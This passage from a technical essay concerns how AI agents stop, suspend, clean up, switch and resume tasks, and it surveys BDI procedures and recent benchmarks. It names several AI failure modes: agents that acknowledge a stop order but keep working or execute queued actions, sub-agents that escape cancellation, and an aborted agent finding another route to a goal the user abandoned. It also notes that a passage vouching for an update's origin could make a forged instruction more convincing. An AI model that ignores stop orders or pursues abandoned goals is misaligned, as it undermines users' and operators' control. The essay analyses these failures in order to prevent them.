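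Work that an agent has handed to another agent can escape a stop in the same way. Eino cancels only the top-level agent unless the developer turns on an option that extends the cancellation to sub-agents. CloudWeGo advises leaving this option off when in doubt. This default may suit a chat service where a user has lost patience, but it seems wrong for a stop meant to prevent harm.

A system can make waiting safer by revoking the agent's authority before stopping its work. Zhang and colleagues built RETIRE, which gives each execution a version and lets only the current version publish output or save state. When a user revises a task, RETIRE first revokes the old version's authority. It then limits how much longer the old work can run and certifies which completed part the new version can reuse. In a replay of recorded interruptions to coding agents, it let no obsolete output through. RETIRE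 manages the servers that run models, but a harness could apply the same idea to tools. As soon as the user stops the plan, the harness could block new payments while it waits for a running action to finish, though it couldn't recall a payment request already sent.

The agent may have legitimate work to do after a stop order. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, counts an agent as safe if it only observes, pauses, holds or cancels operations, saves a checkpoint, reports its status, or asks for confirmation to resume. An agent fails if it executes a queued action, publishes results or resumes without clearance, or if it acknowledges the stop but keeps working.

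Clean-up is harder to classify. Telling the travel office that Alice's trip is on hold is a new external action, taken after she told the agent to stop. It probably counts as holding an operation, but cancelling a flight for a $200 fee probably doesn't. It seems reasonable to let the agent withdraw or hold requests without asking, and to require a person's approval for anything that costs money or can't be reversed. In an emergency, the operator may prefer no clean-up.

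### Suspending from the top down

Thangarajah and colleagues set out a full procedure for suspending a task in a BDI agent. When the agent suspends a goal, it does the following:

1. It tags the goal and every active task below it as inactive, so that none of them begins another step.
2. It returns to the top and marks the goal as suspended.
3. It attaches a reconsideration condition, such as "when more funding arrives", which determines when the agent will look at the goal again.
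4. If it has already chosen a plan for the goal, it runs the plan's suspend method, which is a clean-up procedure that the designer may have supplied.
5. Unless the suspend method decided otherwise, it marks the plan as suspended and deals with whatever the plan was doing. A running action may finish, a wait becomes inactive, and a subgoal goes through the same procedure.

The agent goes through the tree twice because clean-up takes time. Without the first pass, the agent might tell the travel office to stop work while a plan lower in the tree was still asking for more quotes. The second pass starts from the top because a parent's suspend method may abort everything beneath it, which would make suspending each child separately unnecessary.

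It also makes sense to attach the reconsideration condition to the goal before the clean-up starts. Then, if the agent fails partway through, the condition will still bring the goal back to the agent's attention.

Of the earlier options, this is a stop at the end of the current action, though a suspend method can delay it further. The designer may decide to let a short plan that uses no resources run to completion, or to abort a plan that is easy to redo. Either could be sensible for Alice's registration form. Someone who doesn't know what the suspend methods do can't assume that ordering a suspension will halt every subtask.

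Deactivating the wait for quotes also means that nothing in the plan will respond when they arrive. The suspend method can tell the travel office that the trip is on hold, but a reply may already be on its way, so the harness should keep any late reply with the suspended task.

In the 2008 version, a plan gets its "suspended" tag only after its suspend method has run, so the agent can use the tag after a crash to tell whether clean-up finished. The worked example in Harland and colleagues' later version tags the plan before clean-up, so the tag no longer shows whether clean-up finished. An agent that has to survive crashes should add the tag after clean-up or record the completion of clean-up separately.

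### The manuscript example, and why aborting runs the other way

Harland and colleagues trace both operations on the goal of submitting Alice's paper, at the point where the agent is waiting for her manager's clearance and tracking her writing in parallel. The two traces run as follows, slightly condensed:

| Stage | Suspending the submission | Aborting the submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tag the submission goal and everything active below it as inactive | Run the clearance plan's abort method, which cancels the request |
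| 2 | Mark the submission goal and its plan as suspended | Run the tracking plan's default abort method |
| 3 | Suspend the clearance goal and its plan, and cancel the request | Drop the clearance and tracking goals |
| 4 | Suspend the tracking goal and its plan | Run the submission plan's abort method, which cancels the paper number |
| 5 | | Drop the submission goal |

The agent cancels the clearance request whether it suspends or aborts the paper, and sends it again if Alice resumes. It gives up the paper number only when it aborts, since a suspended paper may still need it. Clean-up for a suspension should therefore release what other people are holding for Alice, but keep what she would need to continue.

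Aborting runs from the bottom up. A parent has to wait for its children to finish cleaning up because they may still need something that its own clean-up removes. For example, if the manager's office files clearance requests by paper number, cancelling the number first could make the request impossible to find. Similarly, Alice's agent should cancel the hotel before it gives up the travel authorisation that the cancellation form requires.

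Aborting a plan also counts as a failure for the goal above it. A BDI agent normally responds to a failed plan by trying another plan for the same goal. This is useful if Alice is promoted and no longer needs her manager's approval. The agent aborts the old clearance plan, cancels the request, and gets clearance through the simpler procedure for senior staff. But if she has aborted the goal itself, the agent must not try alternatives, because it could then find another way to book a trip she told it to abandon.

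Alice might also abort the paper while it is on hold. The clearance request is already cancelled by then, so the agent shouldn't cancel it again. In Harland and colleagues' design, the abort method sets a goal, "cancel the clearance request", which the agent can recognise as already achieved. A clean-up method written as a fixed list of commands could cancel the request twice.

The design handles failed clean-up poorly. Harland and colleagues assume that clean-up methods always finish and never fail, which avoids an endless chain of clean-ups. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and if a method does fail, their agent stops running it. For example, if the email cancelling Alice's request bounces, her manager will keep working on the request. A deployed agent should at least record the failure and tell someone.

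Harland and colleagues define the procedures formally and run the manuscript example on a prototype, but they don't prove that the procedures have the desired properties or measure how well they work in practice. The case for the procedures rests on the reasoning behind each step. That reasoning seems sound, and most of it applies equally to a harness around a language model.

### Undoing and compensating

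Undoing an action restores the state that existed before it. An agent can undo an edit to Alice's spreadsheet by loading the old version, provided nobody else has changed the file since. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. If the agent cancels the flight and the airline refunds $450 of the $500, Alice still loses $50, and the seat may now cost more.

Many agent actions can't be undone, only compensated for. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't make the recipient unread the first one. Harland and colleagues attach clean-up methods to plans rather than to individual actions, partly because the agent reasons about plans and partly because a separate method for every action would add overhead. The best compensation also often depends on the whole plan. If Alice has booked a flight and a hotel as a package, cancelling each separately could cost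 more than cancelling the package.

Software engineers call a sequence of steps a "saga" if later failures trigger compensation for earlier steps. LangGraph supports this through error handlers. In one of LangChain's examples, a payment step retries after a connection error, up to three attempts. If it still fails, a handler runs and the workflow continues to its final step.

However, a failed payment step may still have taken the money, so LangChain advises asking the provider what happened before compensating or continuing. An agent that skips this check might request a refund for a payment that never went through, or tell Alice that the flight isn't booked when it is.

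Error handlers also won't do all the clean-up that a pause requires. When a LangGraph workflow pauses for human input, it bypasses the error handler, as it should, because asking Alice a question shouldn't trigger a refund. The developer therefore has to put clean-up for the pause somewhere else, such as in a node that runs before it. A hard kill prevents both kinds of clean-up from running, so whatever starts the agent next has to check for unfinished work.

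### Interrupting a model while it reasons

The harness could safely abandon the model calls discussed so far, but the person interrupting may want an answer from the reasoning already done, or may want the model to take in new information without starting over. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests both cases on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

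The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and further tests included models with up to 120 billion parameters. The tasks were 500 school-level word problems from GSM8K, the MATH-500 set, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers first let a model reason to the end. They then cut that reasoning off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. They used three kinds:

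- A hard interrupt closes the reasoning section, so that the model has to answer. A stricter version also forces it to begin the answer in a set format.
- A soft interrupt asks the model to hurry but lets it go on reasoning.
- An update changes the problem, for example by correcting a number.

After hard interrupts, the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and give better answers the longer they have run. Accuracy generally rose with later cuts, though Magistral was an exception on some tasks. The pattern was clearest on problems of medium difficulty. An early cut made almost no difference on the easiest problems, and the models did badly on the hardest ones anyway. In a test with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, cutting at the end of a paragraph produced the same trends as cutting at arbitrary points, so reasoning seems to have no equivalent of the step boundary.

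The first failure in the study is "reasoning leakage", in which a model continues its reasoning inside the answer. This often happened after an early hard interrupt on a difficult problem, and made the answer up to ten times as long as usual. In one programming example, the model filled its code with comments debating how to solve the problem, including "I'm stuck". Forcing the answer format shortened answers to mathematics problems but reduced accuracy, and it had little effect on code. A harness that must stop the model by a deadline therefore has to limit the length of the answer too, or end the call.

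Soft interrupts caused what the study calls "panic", in which the model ends its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. The researchers counted a case as panic if the model used less than 1% of its remaining context before it closed its reasoning. That measures only how abruptly the reasoning ended, but it agreed with human judgement on 90% of a sample of 50. Rates for GPT-OSS-20B were as follows:

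| Point of interruption | Panic rate, AIME | Panic rate, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

In one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the possible draws would win a prize. When told to hurry, it repeated that number correctly but got the final division wrong, answering 106 instead of 116. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on the harder tasks, and the study attributes most of the drop to panic. Asking a model to hurry when it was 90% done sometimes made it write more than it would have without the request.

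Updates did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 60% when they came late. The main failure after an update was "self-doubt", in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues with the old problem. This accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% mark, although GPT-OSS rarely did it. The researchers partly fixed the problem by adding a short passage, written as if by the model itself, in which it says it has verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500, and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. With the passage added, continuing usually took less reasoning than starting again. A harness should add such a passage only after checking where the update came from, because it would also make a forged instruction more convincing.

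Most of the models tested are small, and all of those in the main experiments have open weights. The experiment requires access to a model's reasoning while it is being written, which companies with closed models don't provide. As a substitute, the researchers turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and asked it to think in its visible answer. All three failures appeared, but the model performed far below its usual level, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves normally. The researchers also interrupted the models only once per problem and gave them no tools.

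The evidence that larger models do better is mixed. GPT-OSS-120B leaked less reasoning than the 20-billion-parameter version but panicked more often (52.8% against 30.7%). Training models to handle interruptions might help more than making them larger, and the researchers suggest such training but did not try it. Zou and colleagues found related problems in tool-using agents across all kinds of mid-task changes. They tested six models on website tasks, and even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with what the user now wanted.

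These results matter for clean-up as well as answers. A harness with 30 seconds left before a forced shutdown might prompt the model to wrap up quickly and write a note for its successor. That prompt is a soft interrupt, and a model that rushes a competition problem may also rush the note and leave out the hotel. The harness should build the record from its own log and use the model's note only to supplement it.

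## Switching to another plan and remembering to return

Alice's agent can now stop the trip cleanly, but it still has to decide whether the laptop should come first. In Thangarajah and colleagues' original story, the trip matters more. Both purchases draw on one account, so the agent suspends the laptop purchase until more money arrives. If Alice's current laptop has died, however, replacing it should come first.

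They list what should affect an agent's commitment to a task, including the task's value, its deadline, the resources it still needs, its chance of success, and how many other goals or agents depend on it. They also include the effort already spent, which is more doubtful. An hour spent comparing hotels is a reason to continue only if it has reduced the work left to do.

An agent may have reason to pause a task even when no other task has higher priority. The trip and laptop tasks both end with an invoice to the same office, so the agent could hold the first invoice until the second is ready and submit them together.

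### Priorities that change with the situation

A programmer can write priorities into a plan. Ernest Davis's 1992 task language has an expression that means "carry out T2, interrupting it whenever T1 requires". ConGolog, a logic-based language for programming agents, has a similar expression for running two programs at once while giving the first higher priority. Ismail and Shapiro object that once an agent has started such a step, it has no obvious way to change which part has priority.

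The agent stores priorities as beliefs of the form "act A has priority over act B at time t". An operator can add one in plain English while the agent is working. Two acts with no stated ranking count as equal. The agent normally ranks a sequence of acts by its first act alone.

When new acts become due, the agent puts them together with whatever it is already doing and runs a procedure called p-do-all, which works as follows:

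1. It finds the acts that nothing else in the set outranks, counting the first act of each sequence.
2. It stops any running act that is not among them.
3. It starts the top acts that aren't already running.
4. Once these have achieved their goals, it runs p-do-all on everything left, including the acts it stopped and the later acts of any sequence it began.

The block-carrying robot, for example, might pick up the block and sense at the same moment that it is holding the block and that its battery is low. The first perception makes the rest of the sequence due (through the stored cascade), and the second makes recharging due. If recharging outranks going to the table, the robot goes to the charger with the block still in its gripper. Once recharged, it runs p-do-all on the rest of the sequence and takes the block to the table. If the battery had run low on the way to the table, step 2 would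 have stopped the robot's movement before it went to recharge.

If the robot is already at the table, putting the block down has higher priority than recharging, so under the same procedure the robot puts it down first. A program that always recharged first would have made the robot carry the block away again.

An agent that compares only the first step of each plan can decide quickly, but it can miss an urgent step later in a plan. If conference registration closes tonight and the plan puts the hotel first, an agent that compares "reserve a hotel" with "buy a laptop" won't take the deadline into account. Alice's agent should give each remaining step the deadline of the most urgent step that depends on it.

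### When leaving is worth more than continuing

A ranking orders two tasks but doesn't measure the difference between them. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) quantify the choice in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. They use options, which are courses of action, each with three parts: the states where the agent may start the option, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for ending it.

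Let μ be the agent's policy for choosing among options. The agent is in state s, partway through option o, and compares two quantities:

- Q^μ(s, o) is the expected reward from here if the agent continues with o until it ends and then follows μ.
- V^μ(s) is the expected reward from here if the agent drops o now and lets μ choose again.

The agent should interrupt option o when Q^μ(s, o) < V^μ(s). If μ always picks the most valuable option, V^μ(s) is the value of the best option. For example, if finishing the hotel booking first is worth 40 in total and turning to the laptop first is worth 46, the agent should pause the booking and switch to the laptop.

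Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent following this rule never does worse, on average, than one that finishes every option. From any state where an interruption might occur, it does strictly better. The argument has four steps:

1. Compare two agents that start the same option. One always finishes it, the other applies the rule, and both follow μ afterwards.
2. Whenever the rule doesn't trigger, the two agents behave identically.
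3. Whenever it triggers in some state s, the second agent can expect V^μ(s) from then on, while the first can expect only Q^μ(s, o), which is smaller.
4. Applying the rule to one option therefore can't lower the expected reward. The same reasoning covers the next option, and the one after that, so applying it every time can't lower the reward either.

In one example, an agent crosses an open space using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for a landmark. If the agent must reach each landmark before choosing another controller, its best route takes 600 steps. With interruption, it can switch controllers before reaching a landmark, so it cuts corners and takes 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425, so interruption removes about 72% of the extra steps with almost no extra computation. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the interruption method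 from discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, to the average reward over time, which suits an agent that runs indefinitely.

The proof assumes that the agent has the true values of continuing and of choosing again, and that switching takes no extra work. But Alice's agent uses a language model, which can only roughly estimate what a task is worth, and switching away from the trip means running clean-up, saving a record, and logging in to the airline's site again later.

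### The cost of switching

If switching plans loses c in value, the agent should switch only when the alternative's estimated value exceeds that of continuing by more than c. Without this margin, small changes in the estimates can make the agent switch back and forth.

Suppose the agent reviews its tasks every ten minutes. Ten minutes of work on the hotel is always worth 10. Ten minutes on the laptop is worth 11, then 9, then 11 again, because prices keep changing. Each switch costs 3. Starting on the hotel, the agent makes six reviews:

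| Rule | Switches | Value of the work | Cost of switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch whenever the other task is worth more | 6 | 63 | 18 | 45 |
| Switch only if the lead exceeds 3 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The first agent always works on the more valuable task but still ends up with a quarter less value. If a sale ending tonight raised the value of the laptop task to 20 for one period, its lead of 10 would make up for switching and switching back, so the agent should switch.

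The comparison should cover the whole time the agent expects to be away. A lead of 1 justifies a switch if it will last for an hour, but not if it will vanish in ten minutes. A developer can model this by treating the current task as part of the state and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the task changes. Sutton and colleagues' proof then applies again.

A margin also protects against bad estimates, since an agent that switches plans over every small difference will often respond to noise. But a large margin makes the agent slow to respond to real emergencies. An order to stop from someone with authority over the agent shouldn't have to pass this test.

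### A stack or a pool

Once the agent turns to the laptop, the trip has to wait somewhere. In a stack, the agent always returns to the task it suspended most recently. In a pool, it can return to any suspended task, and it reconsiders them as circumstances change. Thangarajah and colleagues compare their own design, which is a pool, with three established platforms:

| Platform | What suspends a goal | How the goal comes back |
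|---|---|---|
| JAM | A more important goal becomes applicable | When that goal is complete, JAM checks the older goal's context. It resumes from the same point if the context still holds and drops the goal if not |
| Jadex | The goal's context stops holding | When the context holds again, the goal becomes an option that the agent may choose |
| Jason | The program calls `.suspend()` | The program calls `.resume()` |

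JAM's method behaves like a stack when one interruption follows another. Jadex is closer to a pool, because the developer designs a separate deliberation mechanism for each application to decide which options become active. However, when Jadex suspends a goal, it terminates the goal's plans and subgoals. If a Jadex agent suspended Alice's trip, it would have to work out again that it had already bought the flight. Jason provides the basic commands and leaves the policy to the programmer.

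In Thangarajah and colleagues' pool, the agent considers a suspended task in its next round of deliberation once the task's reconsideration condition becomes true. The agent may then resume the task, leave it suspended under a new condition, abort it, or start something else.

The difference matters most when interruptions are nested. Suppose the agent pauses the trip planning to buy the laptop, and the shop declines Alice's card. The agent then pauses the purchase to ask the bank to unblock the card, and the bank says it will reply in three days. Conference registration closes tomorrow. With a strict stack, the agent can't return to the trip until it has dealt with the bank and bought the laptop, so Alice misses the deadline. The agent could have continued planning the trip while the card was blocked, by reserving a hotel that takes payment on arrival and charging the registration to her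 employer.

With a pool, the agent can give the trip a condition such as "when the laptop is ordered, or by noon the day before registration closes". It then returns to the trip in time, whatever the bank does. The p-do-all procedure turns to lower-priority acts only after the top ones have achieved their goals, so it would help here only if the agent treated the request to the bank as complete once it was sent.

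An agent that keeps suspended tasks in a pool can also fail to return to some of them. A condition such as "when more funding arrives" may never become true, or may become true without the agent noticing. Two tasks can each wait for the other to finish. The agent may also choose something more important than a minor task every time it deliberates. A simple safeguard is to give every suspended task a latest review date and tell Alice about any task that has passed its review date more than once.

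### How people remember to return

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment while busy with something else. They distinguish it from retrospective memory, the ability to recall the past. For example, someone who can recall, when asked, that they promised to post a letter may still walk past the postbox without remembering to post it.

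Early models of human problem solving often assumed that people keep goals in a stack, with the right goal always available when the previous one ends. Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue in *Memory for goals* that this was a convenient simplification that researchers came to treat as a theory. When a task doesn't force an order, people order their goals in highly idiosyncratic ways. They also systematically forget certain kinds of goals, such as replacing the fuel cap after filling the tank.

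In their model, goals are ordinary memories, and the most active one directs behaviour. Activation depends on use:

m = ln(n/√T)

Here n is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since they formed it, in tenths of a second. The model assumes that a person can bring a goal to mind about ten times a second, so someone who concentrates on a new goal for two seconds gives it an activation of ln(20/√20), or about 1.5. If they then think about other things, its activation falls to about −0.2 a minute after they formed it. That is below the model's threshold for retrieval and far below the activation of a goal they have just adopted.

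Three constraints follow:

- **Interference.** Old goals fade gradually, so a new goal has to compete with whatever remains of them.
- **Strengthening.** It takes time to make a new goal active enough to direct behaviour, but too much strengthening makes it interfere with later goals. With a new goal every seven seconds, the best compromise is one to two seconds for each.
- **Priming.** A person can recover a suspended goal only with the help of a cue. The cue has to be present before they leave the goal, so that they can link the two, and again when they should return.

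The third constraint makes the "interruption lag", the time between an alert and the interruption, especially important. While a phone is ringing, for example, a person has a few seconds to notice something that will later remind them where they were. Altmann and Trafton tested the model against timing and error data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people must set goals aside and return to them. Their claims about everyday interruptions are predictions from that model.

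Later experiments support the idea that returning takes effort. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people during a similar puzzle and found that they took longer to recover a goal after a longer suspension or a more complex interruption. Altmann and Trafton (2007) found that people regained their speed gradually, over about ten responses or 15 seconds. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) fits an extended version of that model to data from a classic prospective-memory experiment.

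Software doesn't need to copy the decay, because a saved file doesn't fade, but it still needs a cue. Before Alice's agent sets the trip aside, it should link the trip to something it will encounter later, such as the laptop's order confirmation. A "resume trip" note will help only if something causes the agent to read it.

### Testing prospective memory in language models

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week. An agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday activities, and decides whether to carry out any of the tasks it has been saving for later. Some of the 81 scored tasks depend on the time and others on an event, and some events appear only if the agent checks a hidden channel such as an inbox. The test also includes cancelled tasks, rescheduled tasks, and 74 lures,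 which are actions the agent should ignore.

The score combines missed tasks and wrong actions:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks the agent carried out, FP is the number of actions it took when they weren't due, and FN is the number of due tasks it missed. An agent that does 60 of the 81 tasks on time and takes 20 actions that weren't due scores 120/161, or about 75%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in several setups:

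| Setup | Average F1 | Wrong actions, all eight models | Success on tasks set on an earlier day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% |
| Running to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% |
| Periodic reminders the agent can turn on | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% |
| Automatic reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% |
| Automatic reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% |
| Coordinator with three specialist agents | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% |

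The best result was 79.1%, from GPT-5.4 with optional reminders. No setup worked best for every model. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, scored 78.9% with no aid and lower with every aid.

The reminders only prompted the agent to consider checking its channels, without naming a task or indicating whether anything was due. Reminders every 30 minutes helped agents find hidden events, but the agents still completed only 15.8% of the tasks that depended on channels other than the clock, compared with 10.0% with optional reminders. They also took more than twice as many wrong actions as agents with no aid, seemingly because they treated each prompt as a reason to act.

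*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model will speak up when a situation calls for it. Its 1,265 tasks introduce a fact early in a conversation, such as a cello in the boot of a taxi, and later a trigger, such as the user's arrival. The model should then mention the cello without being asked. In one part of the benchmark, the user suspends a task to deal with something else, and the model should prompt the user to return to it once the interruption ends.

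GPT-4.1 did this in 96.4% of the 56 scenarios when the trigger came alone, but in only 23.2% when the same message also contained another request. Success with these combined messages rose to 73.2% if the user had asked at the start for a reminder. When the conversation was about 40,000 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), the model never succeeded with combined messages if the user hadn't asked for a reminder, and succeeded 23.2% of the time if the user had. Alice's agent will often face combined messages, because the message that ends one job is likely to include a request for the next one.

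Poor recall doesn't fully explain these failures. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o answered direct questions about the planted facts with at least 98% accuracy in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but its success at acting on them unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40%. A test that asks an agent what it was doing before the interruption could therefore greatly overstate its reliability.

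More reasoning helped models remember to act, but it also made them act more often when they didn't need to. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting intervened in 91.6% of cases where the trigger came with another request, but when the problem had already been resolved, it correctly stayed silent only 43.9% of the time. Both benchmarks used models weaker than today's best, so current scores are probably higher. The trade-off between missing a task and acting needlessly may persist, since it appeared in both weak and strong models.

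### Keeping intentions outside the model

A harness can take over some of this work. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, built a store that records each intention's trigger, action and status (pending, done or cancelled). At every step, the system adds new intentions and updates any that the user has changed. Ordinary code then handles exact times and selects the intentions that might be due. The model checks any relevant channels, judges whether an event has happened, and decides what to do.

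With this store, DeepSeek-Chat's PM-Bench score rose from 67.7% to 82.9%. It missed none of the seven tasks set on an earlier day, compared with four without the store. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, went from 4.2% to 66.2%. DeepSeek-Chat needed more computation with the store, taking 16.4 minutes to run the simulated week instead of 1.3. All these results come from one simulated week, and seven tasks are too few to show that an agent will reliably remember things overnight.

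Zhao and Wu also tried six conventional memory systems, which retrieve notes related to the current situation. With DeepSeek-Chat, all six scored lower than the model did without a memory system. A note about booking a hotel may resemble a message about hotels even when it isn't time to make the booking.

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a better result for retrieval, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the same benchmark from 52% to 66%. Whether retrieval helps therefore seems to depend on the model and the setup. Their system, Pro-Memory, reached 76%. It keeps a list of pending intentions, each linked to the messages that support it, and decides separately whether to act, look for more information or wait. It removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it.

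In one case, the agent was supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time, but the user later cancelled the call. Two rival systems proposed the call too early because related events triggered the reminder, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation. Pro-Memory waited, removed the intention when the user cancelled, and did not propose the call.

With Claude models, Pro-Memory also used feedback from the benchmark after each simulated day, which a deployed agent wouldn't normally have. But GPT-4o improved from 48% to 70% without that feedback, so the feedback can't explain the whole gain.

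When Bei and colleagues removed parts of the system, discarding the list of pending intentions at each new event lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by only about two points. Removing the links to supporting messages lowered Haiku's score by more than eight points and more than doubled its rate of false alarms. Discarding the list may have had a small effect because the acting model could still find earlier tasks in its context window. Losing the list would probably do more damage in a job long enough for the harness to summarise the conversation.

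For Alice's trip, the harness can check the time and the status of the laptop task, and show the model the trip's full record when either condition is met. It should use a separate request for this, so that the model doesn't have to handle the reminder and Alice's latest request at once. The model then has to judge only what ordinary code can't, such as whether an email from the shop confirms her order or advertises another laptop.

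## Deciding whether to resume, and from which saved state

Suppose the laptop takes three weeks to arrive, and its arrival meets the condition Alice's agent attached to the trip. The saved record still lists the hotel as the next step. But by then the budget or authorisation may be gone, the hotel may cost more than $180 a night, and Alice may have booked a room herself or lost interest in the conference. The record would not show any of these changes, because nothing updated it while the trip was on hold.

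Some harnesses resume automatically. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark whose agents work on AI research problems for 12 to 24 hours, the harness reloads the conversation after a crash and the agent "proceeds as if no interruption occurred". That seems reasonable, since a network failure doesn't change the research problem. But an agent planning a trip has to decide whether to continue, because the trip depends on prices, budgets and people, which can change during an interruption.

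### The BDI procedure for resuming

Combining the accounts of Thangarajah and colleagues and Harland and colleagues, a BDI agent resumes a task as follows:

1. The reconsideration condition becomes true.
2. The agent weighs the goal against its other goals. It may leave the trip suspended because something more important is resuming at the same time, or abort it because no travel money is left.
3. If it decides to resume, it removes the "suspended" mark from the goal. If it had never chosen a plan for the goal, it now chooses one in the usual way.
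4. If it had chosen a plan, it marks that plan as active and runs the plan's resume method, if the designer supplied one.
5. If the plan has no resume method, the agent checks the plan's in-conditions, which must hold for as long as the plan runs. If they hold, the next steps proceed, and the agent goes through the same procedure for each suspended subgoal.
6. If an in-condition fails, the agent aborts the plan and looks for another plan for the same goal.

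Both papers argue for step 2, but neither makes it the default. Unless the developer writes their own deliberation, the agent goes straight from step 1 to step 3, and the in-conditions are the only protection against continuing a plan that no longer makes sense.

The default procedure can also make the agent abandon a goal it could still achieve. Thangarajah and colleagues' registration plan needs a live web session, which expires during a long suspension. When the agent resumes, it finds the in-condition false, aborts the plan, finds no other way to enter Alice's details, and fails the goal, even though it only needed to log in again. A resume method can do this, which is why the agent runs the method before it checks anything. The 2008 paper also suggests a more general remedy, in which the agent keeps the task suspended and adopts the goal of making the failed condition true again.

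Pre-conditions cause the opposite problem, because the agent checks them when it selects a plan and by default never again. Suppose the hotel plan has the pre-condition "at least $540 left in the travel budget", which covers three nights at $180. This was true when the agent chose the plan, but the laptop was then paid for from the same account, leaving less than $540. On resuming, the agent would choose a room, fill in the form, and discover the shortage only when the payment failed. The designer can avoid this by repeating the check in the resume method or by making the budget requirement an in-condition instead.

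The agent should also check whether the goal still needs to be achieved. If Alice has booked her own room, the hotel goal's success condition already holds, and the agent only has to abort the plan and clean up after it.

### Checking for stale work

An agent built from a language model rarely has in-conditions, so its harness needs another way to check whether saved work is out of date. The easiest to program is an age limit. *NORA* (2026), a research agent for spatial data, gives the example of treating checkpoints older than 24 hours as stale. But one limit doesn't suit every saved fact, since a hotel price can change in an hour, while the conference dates will probably stay the same for months.

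A harness can instead compare current conditions with those it recorded at the start. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) does not resume a batch of tests if the code, its dependencies or the environment has changed. This works well for experiments, where any difference could spoil the results. It would be too strict for Alice's trip, because something will always have changed in three weeks, and most changes won't matter.

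*PACMI* (2026) narrows the question by tracking which stored records depend on which others. When new evidence replaces one record, the system updates the validity of every record that depends on it, but keeps the old records as history. If the conference moves by a week, the flight dates and hotel nights become invalid, but Alice's passport details remain valid. The old flight booking has to stay on record because someone has to cancel it.

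A resumed run should never take its instructions, tools or rules from the saved state. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) rebuilds all three on resuming, so the run follows the current rules rather than those in force when it stopped. If Alice's employer tightened its travel policy during those three weeks, a harness that restored the old prompt would also restore the old policy.

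The evidence is mixed on whether capable models notice stale work without any of these measures. One task in *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, starts with a half-finished software release. The agent has to add a missing file and send an email without duplicating the task and calendar entry that already exist. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90% and Kimi-K2.5 17%, mainly because Opus looked at the existing work before acting. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether 18 models take account of the time between messages when deciding to call a tool. They often didn't, and relied either too much or too little on earlier results.

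Noticing that time has passed isn't enough either. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a saved conversation about an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. When the models looked up the date, 42 of 92 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. In 116 of a wider set of 346 answers with visible reasoning, the model noted that the date had passed and then told the user to prepare anyway.

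Su and colleagues then gave the models more of the answer. Putting today's date in the prompt cut the errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. Stating that the appointment date had passed cut them from 73 to none in 123. The number of errors varied widely between models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made none even without help. As a side effect of the fix, about half of the answers now used words suggesting that the appointment had taken place (some of them hedged), although the record didn't show whether the user went. An agent told that the registration deadline has passed could similarly assume that Alice is registered.

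*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) compares showing an agent the current value with reminding it to check. In the clinic-booking task, the location of a session changes after the agent has seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder to verify the details and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when it showed the current location. On insurance claims, where a policy limit changes partway through, Opus 5 checked again unprompted and got all ten right. Claude Sonnet 5 went from one in ten to nine in ten when the page showed the current policy, though that gain wasn't significant after correction for all the tests in the paper.

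A harness resuming Alice's trip should therefore fetch the current price, budget and authorisation itself, compare them with the saved ones, and give the model the result. Reminding the model to check whether anything has changed is much easier, but it barely helped in the clinic task.

### Newest saved and newest supported

An agent that keeps several checkpoints has to decide which one to resume from, as well as whether to resume. In Zhang and Liu's example, an agent editing a document saves an approved version as checkpoint A, then an experimental edit as checkpoint B. The edit fails a required check, and a later tool call also fails. Restarting would repeat the approved work, and restoring the newest checkpoint would bring back the failed edit. The agent should go back to A, provided that A's approval still applies and the rules allow another attempt.

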